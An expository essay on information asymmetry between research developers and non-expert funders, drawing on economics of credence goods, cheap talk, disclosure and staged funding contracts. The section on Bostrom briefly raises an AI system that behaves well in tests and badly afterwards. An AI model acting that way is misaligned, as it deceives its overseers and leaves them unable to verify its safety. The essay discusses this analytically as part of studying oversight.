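# Information asymmetry between technical developers and non-expert funders over research progress

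## What funders cannot see, and what they cannot judge

Economists use the term "information asymmetry" for a transaction in which one side knows something relevant that the other does not. It is a persistent feature of research funding. Investors put money into fusion companies, ministries pay for weapons programmes, and technology groups buy stakes in AI laboratories, but few of these funders employ people who could do the work themselves. They learn about progress mostly from the developer, the person or organisation doing the research, who knows the state of the work first and usually wants the money to continue. The funder has to decide whether to keep paying long before there is a product to examine.

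Economists treat this as a principal–agent problem. A principal wants a task done and an agent does it, but their interests differ and the agent knows more. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) gives the example of a buyer who has no time to look at houses and hires an agent to look. The buyer cannot tell how many houses the agent visited or how hard the agent bargained, which is a problem of hidden effort. If the agent also noticed damp in the cellar but kept quiet to close the sale and collect the fee, that is a problem of hidden information, which can occur even when the agent has worked very hard.

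Effort is hidden when the funder cannot tell whether a laboratory team spent the year on the agreed problem or on something better for its members' careers. Information is hidden when the team has learned something about its chances of success that the funder has not. Fixing one problem can worsen the other. A large bonus for success gives the team a reason to work, but it also gives a team that privately knows success has become very unlikely a reason to keep the project going, since even a small chance of the bonus is worth having while the funder pays for the work.

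### Progress without output

*Funding Science in an Uncertain World* (Bjerke, Ottaviani and Oxley, 2022) lists several things that nobody can know when research begins: whether it will lead to a discovery, whether other scientists will see the point of the discovery, and whether anything useful will come of it. Given this uncertainty, progress is best understood as a change in the probability that a project will succeed, in the time it will take or in the money it still needs. The developer knows about these changes, but a visitor to the laboratory could not see them.

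Suppose a team has ten candidate materials, exactly one of which will work. If it tests them in random order, it will need 5.5 tests on average. After six failures, four candidates remain, and the team will need 2.5 more tests on average. It has more than halved the expected remaining work, but it can show only six failures. A team whose idea is wrong, and whose ten candidates are all useless, would also have six failures at this point. A funder who cannot judge whether a working material was likely to be among the ten cannot tell the two teams apart from their results.

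A finding is an intermediate result of this sort, one that changes the odds of success but has no payoff of its own. Knowing it can still be worth a lot of money. Suppose a project needs another $150 million, has a 20 per cent chance of success, and will be worth $1 billion if it succeeds. Continuing is worth $200 million minus $150 million, or $50 million. An experiment will then, with equal likelihood, raise the chance of success to 30 per cent or lower it to 10 per cent. Continuing would be worth $150 million after good news and minus $50 million after bad news, so a funder who heard bad news would stop and lose nothing further. A funder who hears the result can therefore expect $75 million on average (half of $150 million plus half of zero), while one who pays without hearing it can expect only the original $50 million. The funder loses the $25 million difference by not knowing the result,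 even if nobody lies or shirks.

The value of such a finding lies in how it changes someone's beliefs, and *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (2021) treats the value of research in general the same way. Reviewers of a proposal can only guess how the results will change their minds, whereas reviewers of finished work can see the results and assess their value directly. They can do this because they are scientists. Most funders are not, so seeing the results may do little to help them judge the research.

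### Access and expertise

A funder may not know how research is progressing because it has not seen the evidence (a lack of access) or because it has the evidence but cannot tell what it shows (a lack of expertise).

Investors in drug companies can lack access to information that they would be able to understand. Aboody and Lev (2000), in *Information Asymmetry, R&D, and Insider Gains*, observed that companies did not routinely report even major events such as a drug passing its clinical tests. Investors can use that news without knowing pharmacology because the tests are standard and other people have decided what counts as passing, so one sentence from the company would close most of the information gap.

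Aboody and Lev's example of missing expertise is genome research, which an outsider can follow only after a serious effort to learn the science. An investor given every sequence and notebook from a genomics laboratory would still understand little, because interpreting them requires an expert's knowledge: a sense of what a competent team would have achieved by now, the ability to notice that an expected experiment is missing, and some idea of how much a given result should change the odds. Sending more notebooks does not help, and may even make the investor more dependent on the developer, because the investor will probably ask the developer which pages matter.

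The opposite condition exists too. A scientist at a rival firm could read the notebooks in an afternoon and never gets to see them.

Funders can buy expertise they lack, so their ignorance is partly a matter of price. Aboody and Lev argue that investors will buy knowledge about a firm's research until a little more costs as much as it is worth, and that they generally reach this point well before they know what the managers know. Expertise at the frontier is likely to be expensive, because the few people able to judge the work tend to be employed by the developer or its competitors. Even a hired expert, like a rival scientist, cannot see the work without access to the laboratory.

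### How far research is a credence good

Some goods leave the buyer uncertain even after purchase. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, called them credence goods. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, contrast them with the goods in an older classification, such as petrol, which buyers already know, clothes, which they can inspect in the shop, and wine, which they find out about by drinking it. With surgery and car repair, the buyer may never learn whether the work was needed. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* points out that new brake shoes work just as well if the old ones were sound, and that a patient recovers from a needless appendix operation much as from a necessary one. A bad outcome doesn't prove that the expert missed something either, since a wisdom tooth can start to hurt even if it was healthy at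 the last check-up.

Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, trace fraud to two conditions. The customer lacks the expertise to know what service is needed, and it is cheaper for the same supplier to diagnose the fault and repair it. The customer can see afterwards that the repair was sufficient, but not that it was necessary. They cite a study from the Swiss canton of Ticino, where the general population had a third more operations than doctors and their relatives. This comparison is suggestive at most, because doctors may differ from their neighbours in health and habits. A field experiment in Athens gives stronger evidence. Taxi drivers there took passengers who seemed not to know the city on significantly longer detours.

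Research fits the pattern rather well in one respect, because the developer who diagnoses a need for two more years and another $200 million will also receive the money. If the project then succeeds, the funder knows that the money was enough but not whether half of it would have been.

In other respects the funder is worse off than the motorist. Chiu and Karni assume that the customer pays only if the repair fixes the fault. A research funder has no such guarantee, and honest, competent research often fails. The motorist can also take the same car to a second garage. Even with that option, Chiu and Karni prove that no equilibrium in their market of two competing suppliers is free of fraud. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, are more hopeful. By Chiu and Karni's account of that survey, competition can eliminate fraud if customers are alike,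 if the costs are such that nobody seeks a second opinion, and if the customer can verify which service the supplier provided. A funder who cannot follow the work will struggle to meet the last condition.

However, plenty of research ends in something a layman can judge, such as whether a reactor delivers power to the grid. The finished technology is often closer to the wine than to a credence good, although the funder may wait ten or twenty years to try it. Progress along the way is still a credence good, and that is what the funder is buying each time it agrees to continue. Research whose only product is information remains a credence good even when it is finished. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Give No Credence to Lemons! Some Lessons in Market Research* warned utility managers that suppliers of commissioned studies could easily deliver faulty work undetected.

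Markets have found ways to deal with credence goods. *The Graded Kilobyte* (2026), a proposal for trading AI output as a commodity, gives the example of homeowners who could not tell whether electrical wiring was a fire hazard, and of the insurers who set up Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to certify it for them. Unlike the certification of a toaster design, a grade given to an AI model holds only until the developer retrains the model. A research project is even harder to certify, because each new finding changes what is being assessed.

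### Bostrom's two agency problems

People disagree somewhat about how serious this problem is for artificial intelligence, and one influential view is that it is nothing special. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a philosopher's book about machines that far surpass human intellect, describes two agency problems. The first is between the sponsor of an AI project and the scientists and programmers who carry it out. The second, which Bostrom calls the control problem, is between the project and the system it builds. The developers must ensure that a superintelligent machine does not harm their interests. Bostrom writes that "standard management techniques apply" to the first problem, but he thinks the control problem needs new techniques.

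The techniques Bostrom describes are background checks on key staff, version control (software that records each change to the code) and close oversight by several independent monitors and auditors. He adds that these measures cost money, slow the work and discourage independent thought, and that a project in a close race may skimp on them.

These are mainly defences against a disloyal employee who might sabotage or subvert the project. They help a sponsor much less when everyone on the project, loyal or not, knows more than the sponsor does. Version control shows who changed a line of code, but not whether the research programme is working. For ordinary management to suffice, the sponsor would have to see the evidence itself or employ monitors who see it, understand it and owe nothing to the developer. Bad news would have to reach the sponsor while there was still time to act on it. The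 sponsor would need the power to stop or redirect the work in practice as well as on paper, since whoever has the information tends to gain effective control. It would also have to accept delay while a competitor pressed ahead. A company building a warehouse can usually arrange most of this, but it is much less clear that the sponsor of a frontier AI project can.

The two problems are also less separate than Bostrom's scheme suggests. A sponsor who wants to know whether the developers are managing the control problem must ask the developers. Bostrom argues that their evidence would be weak, because a superintelligent system capable of strategic planning could behave well in tests and badly afterwards. The sponsor would then be relying on assurances that the developers could not verify themselves.

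Funders meet these conditions very unevenly. The table gives tendencies, and individual funders depart from them.

| Funder | Access | Expertise | Power to stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture investor | Regular reports, often a board seat | Some, frequently borrowed from advisers | Strong before each round of staged funding (money released in steps), weak in between |
| Corporate partner | Whatever the contract grants, sometimes the technology itself | Often the highest of the five | Can end its own payments, seldom the project |
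| Shareholder in a listed company | Public reports | Ranges from none to that of a specialist analyst | Can sell the shares, and the research goes on |
| Government | Can demand reports and inspections | High where it runs its own laboratories, low elsewhere | Can cancel, at a political price |
| Philanthropist | Mostly the grantee's own reports | Usually a small staff | Can decline to renew |

### What insiders' trades reveal

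A gap in knowledge is hard to measure because the person measuring it usually lacks the knowledge too. The gap between company officers and shareholders is an exception. American law requires officers to report trades in their own firm's shares, and later price movements give some indication of what they knew. Aboody and Lev used these trades and price movements to study whether officers know more, relative to the market, in firms that do research.

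They expected this for three reasons. Research projects are specific to each firm, so investors learn little about the drugs Merck is developing from the approval of a Pfizer drug, whereas they can learn a fair amount about one retailer from another's sales. Half-finished research isn't traded on a market, so investors have no price to consult. And accountants immediately expense research spending, so the accounts never show a project gaining or losing value.

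Their sample contained 253,038 trades by officers of 10,013 American firms between 1985 and 1997. Of these firms, 3,818 reported research spending and 6,195 reported none. Outsiders did not learn of a trade until it was filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, on average 25 days later. Over that interval, shares that officers had bought beat the market by an average of 3.0 per cent in research firms and 0.9 per cent in the other firms. Aboody and Lev call these raw averages "descriptive and tentative", because many trades came from the same firms and research firms may be riskier.

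For the main test they grouped the firms month by month, over 155 months, and took the return on research firms whose officers were net buyers minus the return on other firms whose officers were net buyers. They then estimated

difference in return = a + b × (market return above the risk-free rate) + d × (size factor) + s × (book-to-market factor) + error

where the size factor is the return on small companies' shares minus that on large ones, and the book-to-market factor is the return on shares that are cheap relative to the firm's book value minus that on expensive ones. The term a is whatever these familiar influences leave unexplained. It came to 1.1 percentage points (t = 2.40, so unlikely to be chance) over roughly 25 days. For scale, Jeng, Metrick and Zeckhauser (1999), in *The Profits to Insider Trading*, found that insiders' purchases across all kinds of firm earned about 0.4 per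 cent a month more than expected. Nearly all of the extra gain came from firms that spent heavily on research. Where research spending relative to sales was above the median, the gap was 2.1 points, and below the median it was 0.2, which is statistically indistinguishable from nothing. When officers sold, research firms' shares did worse than the others by 0.5 points, a weaker result (t = −1.85).

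This does not directly show that the officers were trading on research progress. Firms that spend heavily on research differ from others in many ways, and their officers may have known about orders or prices rather than experiments. The gap did remain when Aboody and Lev compared only trades of similar value. They also looked at trading ahead of changes in the research budget, which officers knew about privately and which certainly concerned research. Officers of research firms bought 0.26 shares for every share they sold over the whole period. The ratio was 0.44 ahead of the reports that disclosed the largest budget increases and 0.07 ahead of those that disclosed the largest cuts. Knowing about a budget change is different from knowing about a finding, but managers presumably raise and cut budgets partly because of what they learn from the laboratory.

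Some of the people on the other side of these trades were professionals. Aboody and Lev cite evidence that more analysts follow research-intensive firms than other firms, and work harder on them, yet prices still moved when the officers' trades became public. On the day a purchase was reported to the regulator, the shares rose by an average of 0.31 per cent in research firms and 0.15 per cent in other firms. The filing showed only that an officer had bought shares, which an investor can understand without knowing any biochemistry.

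## When a developer's silence tells the funder something

Outsiders could learn from the share purchases in Aboody and Lev's data because the officers spent their own money. Developers give up nothing to make most of their claims to funders. Any team can report that its last experiment went well, so a funder who cannot check the report has to ask what the team would have said if the experiment had gone badly.

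In *Signaling Games*, a survey of the theory, Sobel (2007) compares a doctor's framed diploma with a telephone message from an old friend. A patient can reasonably believe the diploma because the doctor faces large penalties for misrepresenting credentials, though the doctor need not display every certificate. The friend can leave any message without penalty, and economists call this kind of communication cheap talk. The diploma is a verifiable claim, which the sender can prove but may choose not to make. A funder can learn only a limited amount from cheap talk, but when a developer's claims are verifiable, the funder can sometimes learn everything, even if the developer keeps quiet.

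### What cheap talk can convey

Cheap talk may convey nothing. In a babbling equilibrium, the sender's message does not depend on what the sender knows, the receiver ignores the message, and neither has a reason to change. Suppose a funder must decide only whether to keep funding a project, and the developer wants the funding to continue regardless of its findings. The developer will say whatever keeps the money coming, and the funder, knowing this, will learn nothing from the message.

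The two sides' interests usually overlap somewhat, since few scientists want to spend ten years on a hopeless project. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a sender can convey in that case. The sender knows a number and sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel proved that the sender always reveals only which of several ranges the number lies in.

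Suppose a project merits some amount between nothing and $100 million, every amount is equally likely, and only the developer knows the right one. The funder wants to grant exactly that amount, while the developer wants $10 million more. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the actual grant and the one it prefers. The developer cannot credibly request an exact amount. If the funder believed such requests, a developer whose project merited $40 million would ask for $50 million. If the funder subtracted $10 million from every request, the same developer would ask for $60 million.

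A developer can credibly send a vaguer message that says only whether the project merits more or less than $30 million. The funder then grants the middle of the range indicated, which is $65 million or $15 million. A developer whose project merits exactly $30 million would like $40 million. Both grants miss that by $25 million, so this developer has no preference between the two messages. Developers whose projects merit less prefer the smaller grant and those whose projects merit more prefer the larger, so all of them tell the truth. With this conflict of interest, no message that distinguishes more than two ranges is credible.

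If the developer wanted only $2 million too much, it could credibly distinguish five ranges, with borders at $4 million, $16 million, $36 million and $64 million. The ranges get wider towards the top because the developer is tempted to exaggerate, so the funder learns more from a modest request than from a large one. The funder's typical error (the root mean square) is about $29 million with no information, $18 million with two ranges and $8 million with five. If the developer wanted $25 million or more too much, it could convey nothing. Sobel and Crawford show more generally that, under some further assumptions, the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar.

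The developer in this example knows only one thing that the funder doesn't. If the developer revealed its ideal grant, the funder could subtract the developer's bias to work out its own ideal grant. Frontier research is seldom like that. A funder who learns which reactor design the developer prefers still doesn't know which design would suit the funder best.

Aybas and Callander (2024), in *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, study an adviser with this much larger advantage. Their decision maker picks an action from a continuous range, and the outcomes across that range follow a random path with a steady drift. The adviser knows the whole path, while the decision maker knows only where it starts, which way it tends to go and how much it fluctuates. If he learns the outcome of one action, he can infer something about similar actions but much less about distant ones.

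In one equilibrium, the adviser recommends the action she wants and the decision maker takes it, knowing that it serves her interests rather than his. The outcome is the same as if she had the authority to decide. He goes along because he cannot work out a better alternative from her recommendation, and departing from it blindly would be risky. The equilibrium fails when a recommendation reveals too much about the other options, and the main result assumes that the adviser's favourite outcome is at least better for the decision maker than doing nothing. Still, it describes a plausible situation for a funder without expertise, who may get clear and sincere advice and end up paying for the developer's favourite project.

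### The unraveling argument

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* groups most theories of direct communication into two families. In one, the sender can lie freely, as above. In the other, the sender can withhold information but cannot lie, and the funder's position looks much stronger.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, imagines a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He can report or conceal any of them but cannot misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can demand a demonstration or the law punishes false advertising. He can still be vague, but if he says the product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer may suspect that it doesn't exceed it by much.

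Suppose a project is equally likely to be worth $0, $50 million or $100 million. The developer knows which and can prove it, and the funder values the project at its expected worth. If every developer kept quiet, the funder would value each project at the average, $50 million, so a developer with a $100 million project would do better by proving its worth. Once those developers speak up, a silent developer's project must be worth $0 or $50 million. The funder then values it at $25 million, so a developer with a $50 million project will prove its worth too. This process, which economists call unraveling, leaves only developers with worthless projects silent, and the funder values any silent developer's project at $0.

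Milgrom's proof does not go step by step, and it covers any number of possible values. Let v be what the evidence shows the project to be worth. The developer could always prove v in full, so whatever report it actually chooses must earn it at least that much:

funder's valuation after the report ≥ v

The funder's valuations are also right on average, because the funder takes the developer's motives into account. Since no valuation is below what the project is worth, none can be above it either, or the average would be too high. So no developer succeeds in hiding anything that matters to the funder. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman, who published on the same question in 1981, with essentially the same argument.

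This result is striking because the funder needs no inspectors or disclosure law. But it depends on four premises: the developer can prove what it knows, proving it costs nothing, the funder knows that the developer has a result, and the funder reads silence sceptically. It also assumes that the developer always wants a higher valuation, but some developers have reasons to look less advanced than they are.

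### When the developer can prove only part of what it knows

If the developer can prove nothing, the funder has only cheap talk to go on. More often, the developer can prove some of what it knows and must ask the funder to trust it about the rest. A fusion company, for instance, can prove that its plasma reached a certain temperature, but can only give an opinion on what this implies for a power plant. Wu (2022), in *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure*, allows for more general preferences and kinds of evidence than Milgrom does, and finds that every equilibrium amounts to a combination of cheap-talk equilibria. Evidence rules out some possibilities, but the limits on cheap talk still apply among those that remain.

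Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only a few of the available observations. The seller then shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. This assumption is sound, but the buyer must know how many observations the seller has. Selective benchmark reporting by AI companies follows the same logic.

Suppose a developer tests a useless method ten times, and each score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. The scores will average about 50, but the best three will average about 82. After thirty tests, the best three will average about 94. A funder who sees three excellent, genuine scores cannot interpret them without knowing whether the developer ran three tests or thirty. Milgrom acknowledges that his main result assumes the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggests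 treating the number of observations as something the buyer cannot verify, but does not pursue this idea.

Extra evidence can mislead a funder too. *The Power of Referential Advice* (Callander, Lambert and Matouschek, 2020) considers experts who add verifiable information to a recommendation, like a doctor who recommends one treatment and also discusses the others. Aybas and Callander, describing this line of work, say the additional information gives the expert leverage over the decision. A developer could honestly prove that two rival approaches had failed, and the funder might not realise there was a third.

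### When the funder doubts that there is a result

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers often withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price if released but would not change the firm's future earnings. One answer is that investors are not sure whether the manager has any information, so a manager who stays silent about bad news can pass for one with no news.

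Take the project worth 0, 50 or 100 again, but let the developer hold a provable result with probability one half. Otherwise it has no result, and it cannot prove that it has none. A developer who holds a 50 or a 100 will disclose it, as before. The silent developers are now of two sorts. Half of all developers have no result, and their projects are worth 50 on average. Another sixth (one half times one third) hold a 0 and are hiding it. The funder's valuation of a silent developer's project is therefore

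(1/2 × 50 + 1/6 × 0) ÷ (1/2 + 1/6) = 37.5

A developer whose project is worth 50 still gains by disclosing, because the funder values silence at 37.5. Only a developer with a project worth 0 hides the result. If the funder had known that a result existed, it would have valued silence at 0, so the developer with the worthless project gains 37.5 from the funder's doubt about whether there is a result.

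The funder does not overpay on average, because silent projects are worth 37.5 on average. Developers who truly have no result lose, because they get 37.5 for projects worth 50. But the funder also loses if it has to decide whether to continue a project. Suppose it owns the silent projects and each needs another 30 to keep going. It will continue them all, since 37.5 exceeds 30, for an expected gain of 7.5 per silent project. If it could identify the worthless quarter and stop them, its expected gain would be 15 per silent project.

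If the developer has a result with probability p, the funder values silence at 50 × (1 − p) ÷ (1 − p + p/3).

| Chance that the developer holds a result | Funder's valuation of a silent developer's project | Share of silent developers who are hiding a 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 45 | 10% |
| 50% | 37.5 | 25% |
| 75% | 25 | 50% |
| 90% | 12.5 | 75% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

Unraveling therefore fails gradually, and a funder who is nearly sure that a result exists learns nearly everything from silence. The rows can also represent successive points in time. If a team began an experiment in January, a funder might think it 25 per cent likely in March that the team had a result and 90 per cent likely by September. Its valuation would fall from 45 to 12.5 even though the developer had said nothing. But the funder has to know roughly how long such an experiment takes, or its valuation may still be 45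 in September.

Early silence is also harder to interpret because research findings arrive one after another. Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011) point out that a manager deciding whether to disclose one piece of news must also consider what other news may arrive later. So a research team with a mediocre finding might reasonably wait for a better one.

Investors sometimes learn that a firm has a result without learning what it is. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* models this case and shows that the firm becomes willing to disclose less favourable results as investors become more likely to know that a result exists. Investors in the model bid for the firm in an auction, and as the chance that each of them knows about the result increases, the expected selling price first falls and then rises. Owners hoping to sell might therefore resist the first small steps towards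 openness even if complete openness would benefit them.

### When disclosure is costly

Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) supplied another reason for silence, which is that disclosure may be expensive. This reason applies even if the funder is certain that the developer has a result. The largest cost often comes from what competitors learn. Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* calls information "proprietary" if disclosing it lowers the firm's future cash flows. AI companies keep commercial secrets partly because of such costs.

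Suppose the project's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and proving it costs the developer 10. The developer will disclose if the value minus 10 exceeds what the funder would assume from silence. The threshold is 20, because if everyone below 20 stays silent, the funder values a silent developer's project at 10, and a developer whose project is worth exactly 20 gets 10 either way. If disclosure costs 25, the threshold rises to 50 and the funder values a silent developer's project at 25. In this example, developers hide every project worth less than twice the cost of disclosure.

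When disclosure is costly, a silent developer may have a fairly good project and a sensible reason for keeping quiet, so a funder who treated silence as proof of failure would sometimes shut down good work. By contrast, when the funder merely doubted that a result existed, every developer who was hiding something in the three-value example had a worthless project.

The two kinds of silence can also have opposite effects on share prices. In *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023) model a manager who discloses only sufficiently good news to investors who have private information of their own. If disclosure is costly and everyone knows that the manager is informed, the shares trade below their expected cash flows. If investors are unsure whether the manager is informed, the shares can trade above their expected cash flows.

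### When the funder is too trusting

The remaining premise is about how the funder reasons, and economists have tested it in the laboratory. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had pairs of people play a disclosure game. The sender sees a number from 1 to 5 and either shows it to the receiver or says nothing, and the receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more for an accurate guess, and the sender earns more for a high one. The sender cannot lie, showing the number is free, and the receiver knows that the sender has seen it. If receivers are sceptical as well, senders should show every number except perhaps the 1, and receivers should guess 1 whenever they see nothing.

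Senders showed the favourable numbers and withheld the unfavourable ones, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they had not seen. The senders seem to have understood this. How much they withheld was closely related to what they said they expected receivers to guess, and those expectations were accurate on average. The withholding therefore looks like a sensible response to trusting receivers rather than a misunderstanding of the game.

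Trusting receivers encourage senders to conceal low numbers. Suppose some receivers treat silence as uninformative and guess the overall average, 3, while the rest guess 1. If more than half are trusting, the average guess after silence is above 2, so a sender with a 2 who cares about the average guess will hide it, as will a sender with a 1. The trusting receivers then guess 3, although the hidden numbers average 1.5.

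This was an abstract game for modest stakes, and an experienced venture investor may well do better. But the experiment removed every other obstacle to unraveling, and senders still hid bad news successfully. Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when players did not get repeated feedback, which makes it a particular problem for research funders. A player who sees the hidden number after each round can learn what silence usually means, but someone who funds a fusion company may wait fifteen years to find out.

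How sceptically people interpret silence also depends on whether the sceptical conclusion would be unpleasant for them. *Motivated Skepticism* (Hagenbach and Saucet, 2022) reports disclosure games in which the hidden information was either neutral or bore on the receiver's self-image. Receivers were significantly less sceptical than in the neutral case when the sceptical reading threatened their self-image, and no more sceptical when it flattered them. The same could plausibly happen to a partner in an investment firm who argued for a project against colleagues' advice and would now have to read the developer's silence as failure, though these experiments did not test this.

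### What a funder without expertise can restore

A developer's proof is useful to the funder only if the funder can recognise it. Sobel defines a game of verifiable information as one where each type of sender has a signal that only that type can send. A genomics laboratory's notebooks might well satisfy this definition, because no failing laboratory could have produced them, but to a funder who cannot interpret them they are still cheap talk. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes an investor faced with an audited financial statement, an earnings forecast that investment bankers have reviewed, and an impressive demonstration of new technology. The auditor has checked the accounts on the investor's behalf, but there may be nobody who has checked the demonstration, which is the item an outsider is least able to judge. To make the technical claims verifiable, a funder can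 hire someone who understands them, or agree with the developer beforehand on a result that a layman can recognise.

Registering experiments in advance helps the funder judge whether an unreported result exists. Before starting, the developer gives the funder a list of the experiments it will run, what each will measure and when each should finish. The funder can then compare the list with the reports. If an experiment should have finished in June and there is no report by August, the funder has good reason to think that a result exists and is bad. It does not need to understand the experiment to notice that the report is missing. The funder can also use the list to check whether three excellent scores came from three tests or thirty, and to partly verify the developer's claim that it has reported everything.

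Even a partial register helps if the developer cannot choose what goes into it. In the example with values of 0, 50 and 100, suppose that a random half of the results come from registered experiments. The funder values silence about a registered result at 0. Where it sees no sign of a registered result, it values silence at about 43 instead of 37.5, because fewer of the silent developers are hiding something. This also benefits honest developers with nothing to report. But a developer can defeat the purpose of the register by running private trials first and registering only the experiments that look promising. It can also claim that an experiment is running late, or describe the outcome so loosely that any result counts as success. An expert would probably catch some of this, but a non-expert funder might not.

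A funder can make disclosure easier by promising confidentiality and paying for the reporting. Lack of expertise is an advantage here, because a philanthropist who could not use a trade secret is fairly safe to tell, whereas a corporate partner with its own laboratory can understand the secret and may be able to copy it. Developers may therefore be least willing to show their evidence to the funders best able to judge it. If a funder gathers information elsewhere, the developer will not necessarily respond by saying less, since Banerjee and colleagues find that public information can lead managers to disclose more.

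Scepticism is harder to restore, because a funder has to know that something is missing before it can be suspicious. Assuming the worst about everything the developer has not mentioned would condemn every project, since no report covers everything. A standard form with a space for each agreed result makes the gaps visible. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, whose experiment builds on the one by Jin and colleagues, cites several studies in which people reasoned better about multiple possibilities when the presentation drew attention to all of them. The funder can also decide before the project starts, before it favours any team, to treat a space left blank after a certain date as a failure. This rule will sometimes penalise a team whose equipment arrived late, so the funder has to choose a date that allows for ordinary delays, and will probably have to ask someone who knows the field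 how long those are.

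## Contracts when only the developer sees the progress

A funder that announces it will count a missing result as failure has already written a simple contract. A more elaborate one could tie pay, deadlines or further funding to research progress. But a contract can depend only on facts that both sides can observe and, in a dispute, prove in court, and findings rarely qualify. The funder therefore has to base the contract on the date, its own spending, whether the finished technology works (which it will normally know), and whatever the developer chooses to report.

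### Paying in stages

Most funders of risky research begin with staged funding, which gives them a chance to stop before each new payment.

Venture investors seem to monitor firms most closely where they know least. Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, studied a random sample of 794 venture-backed firms. The investors concentrated on young and high-technology companies, and they checked on firms more often in industries with few tangible assets and heavy research spending. They could refuse further money to a firm that had little chance of going public. This pattern is consistent with investors staging their funding because they cannot see progress. But a firm with few tangible assets also leaves little to sell if it fails, and an investor might want frequent chances to get out for that reason alone.

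The two sides can negotiate each round of funding when the money runs low, or agree at the start on milestones, such as a working prototype or a number of patents, that oblige the investor to pay the next instalment once they are met. *The Dynamics of Venture Capital Contracts* (Bienz and Hirsch, 2005) compares these arrangements in 464 funding rounds for 290 German firms. Milestones protect the developer as well as the funder, because a developer with no other source of money might otherwise have to accept almost any terms at the next round. Contracts relied more on milestones where the entrepreneur's future bargaining position looked weak, but only to the extent that development was predictable. That probably limits the use of milestones in frontier research, where even the developer may not know which results will come first.

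Sometimes the parties cannot describe the research precisely enough to write an enforceable contract for it. Lerner and Malmendier (2010), in *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements*, studied 580 agreements in biotechnology, where funders worry that researchers will spend the money on other projects. They argue that in such cases the funder should have the option to terminate the agreement and receive broad property rights if it does. The threat of termination keeps the researchers on the agreed project. Terminating must also cost the funder something, or it might end good work just to seize the property. Termination options were more common in agreements where the research could not be specified.

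A drawback of staging is that it gives the developer a reason to make every review go well. Bienz and Hirsch cite theoretical work by Cornelli and Yosha in which an entrepreneur who fears an early shutdown manipulates the information the investor will see. This is easiest when the information is soft, so the firms that seem to need staging most can also undermine it most easily.

### Funding that ends too early

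Staged funding can go wrong even if there are no findings to hide. *The Financing of Innovation* (Bergemann and Hege, 2001) models a project that is either good or bad, and neither side knows which. Whenever the developer spends a round of funding on research, a good project has a fixed chance of success and a bad project has none, so each failure makes both sides more pessimistic. The developer has no money of its own and can divert a round's funding to its own purposes. Neither side can commit beyond the current round.

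Suppose a round costs $10 million and gives a good project a 10 per cent chance of a success worth $1 billion. If a is the probability that the project is good, then

expected return on a round = a × 0.10 × $1 billion = a × $100 million

It makes sense to continue until a falls to 10 per cent, where a round's average return equals its $10 million cost. But the funder wants its $10 million back on average, and the developer, who could keep the money instead of doing the research, must expect to earn at least as much from doing it. A round therefore has to return $20 million on average, so funding ends when a falls to 20 per cent. If a good project and a bad one seem equally likely at the start, funding ends after 14 failed rounds, although it would be worth paying for 21.

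Watching the spending closely doesn't change when the funder stops, and Bergemann and Hege find that it slows funding before then. Suppose the funder sees that the developer diverted the last round of money but cannot prove it in court. Both sides know that the project wasn't tested in that round, so it looks as promising as before, and a funder who cannot commit to stopping will pay for another round. The developer could repeat this indefinitely. To make honest research the better choice for the developer, the funder has to release money more slowly as the project's prospects get worse.

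A funder who cannot see the diversion becomes more pessimistic about the project with every round that passes without success, and eventually stops funding it whatever the developer did with the money. The developer therefore has less to gain from delay. If both sides discount the future at 5 per cent a round, a funder in the example who can see the diversion must start slowing payments when *a* drops below about 25 per cent, while one who cannot see it can pay for every round on time until *a* falls to 20 per cent.

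Hidden spending gives the developer one extra advantage, since after diverting a round of funding it alone knows that the project is still untested. Bergemann and Hege show that this matters less than the funder's greater readiness to stop funding. Funders in the model compete and only break even, so the developer keeps the net gain.

This does not show that ignorance is generally good for research funding. The comparison reverses if the project has a short enough time limit, and it concerns only ignorance about spending. Both kinds of funder see a success as soon as it happens, and the model contains no intermediate findings for either to miss. The result also does not contradict the familiar complaint that organisations keep weak projects going, as drug firms sometimes do, because the managers who make those decisions are seldom spending their own money.

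### Deadlines for progress that nobody can check

Many projects need several discoveries in sequence before they are worth anything, and only the developer may know how many have been made. Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, study a project that needs two breakthroughs. The funder pays the running costs and sees the second breakthrough, which completes the project. Only the developer sees the first, and the developer cannot prove that it happened. At any moment the developer can divert the money instead of working. Both sides know the project is sound, so the only uncertainty is how long it will take, and the funder can bind itself to any contract.

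If the project needed only one breakthrough, a single deadline and a reward for success that shrinks as the deadline approaches would be enough. With two breakthroughs, this contract fails near the end. A developer that still lacks the first breakthrough a month before the deadline has almost no chance of making both. When little time is left, halving it cuts the chance of two breakthroughs to about a quarter, but only halves the money the developer could divert. At some point the developer will stop working and divert the funding to its own use. The funder would like to cancel the project then, but if it announces that it will cancel any project without a first breakthrough by June, every developer will report one by then, whether or not it has made one.

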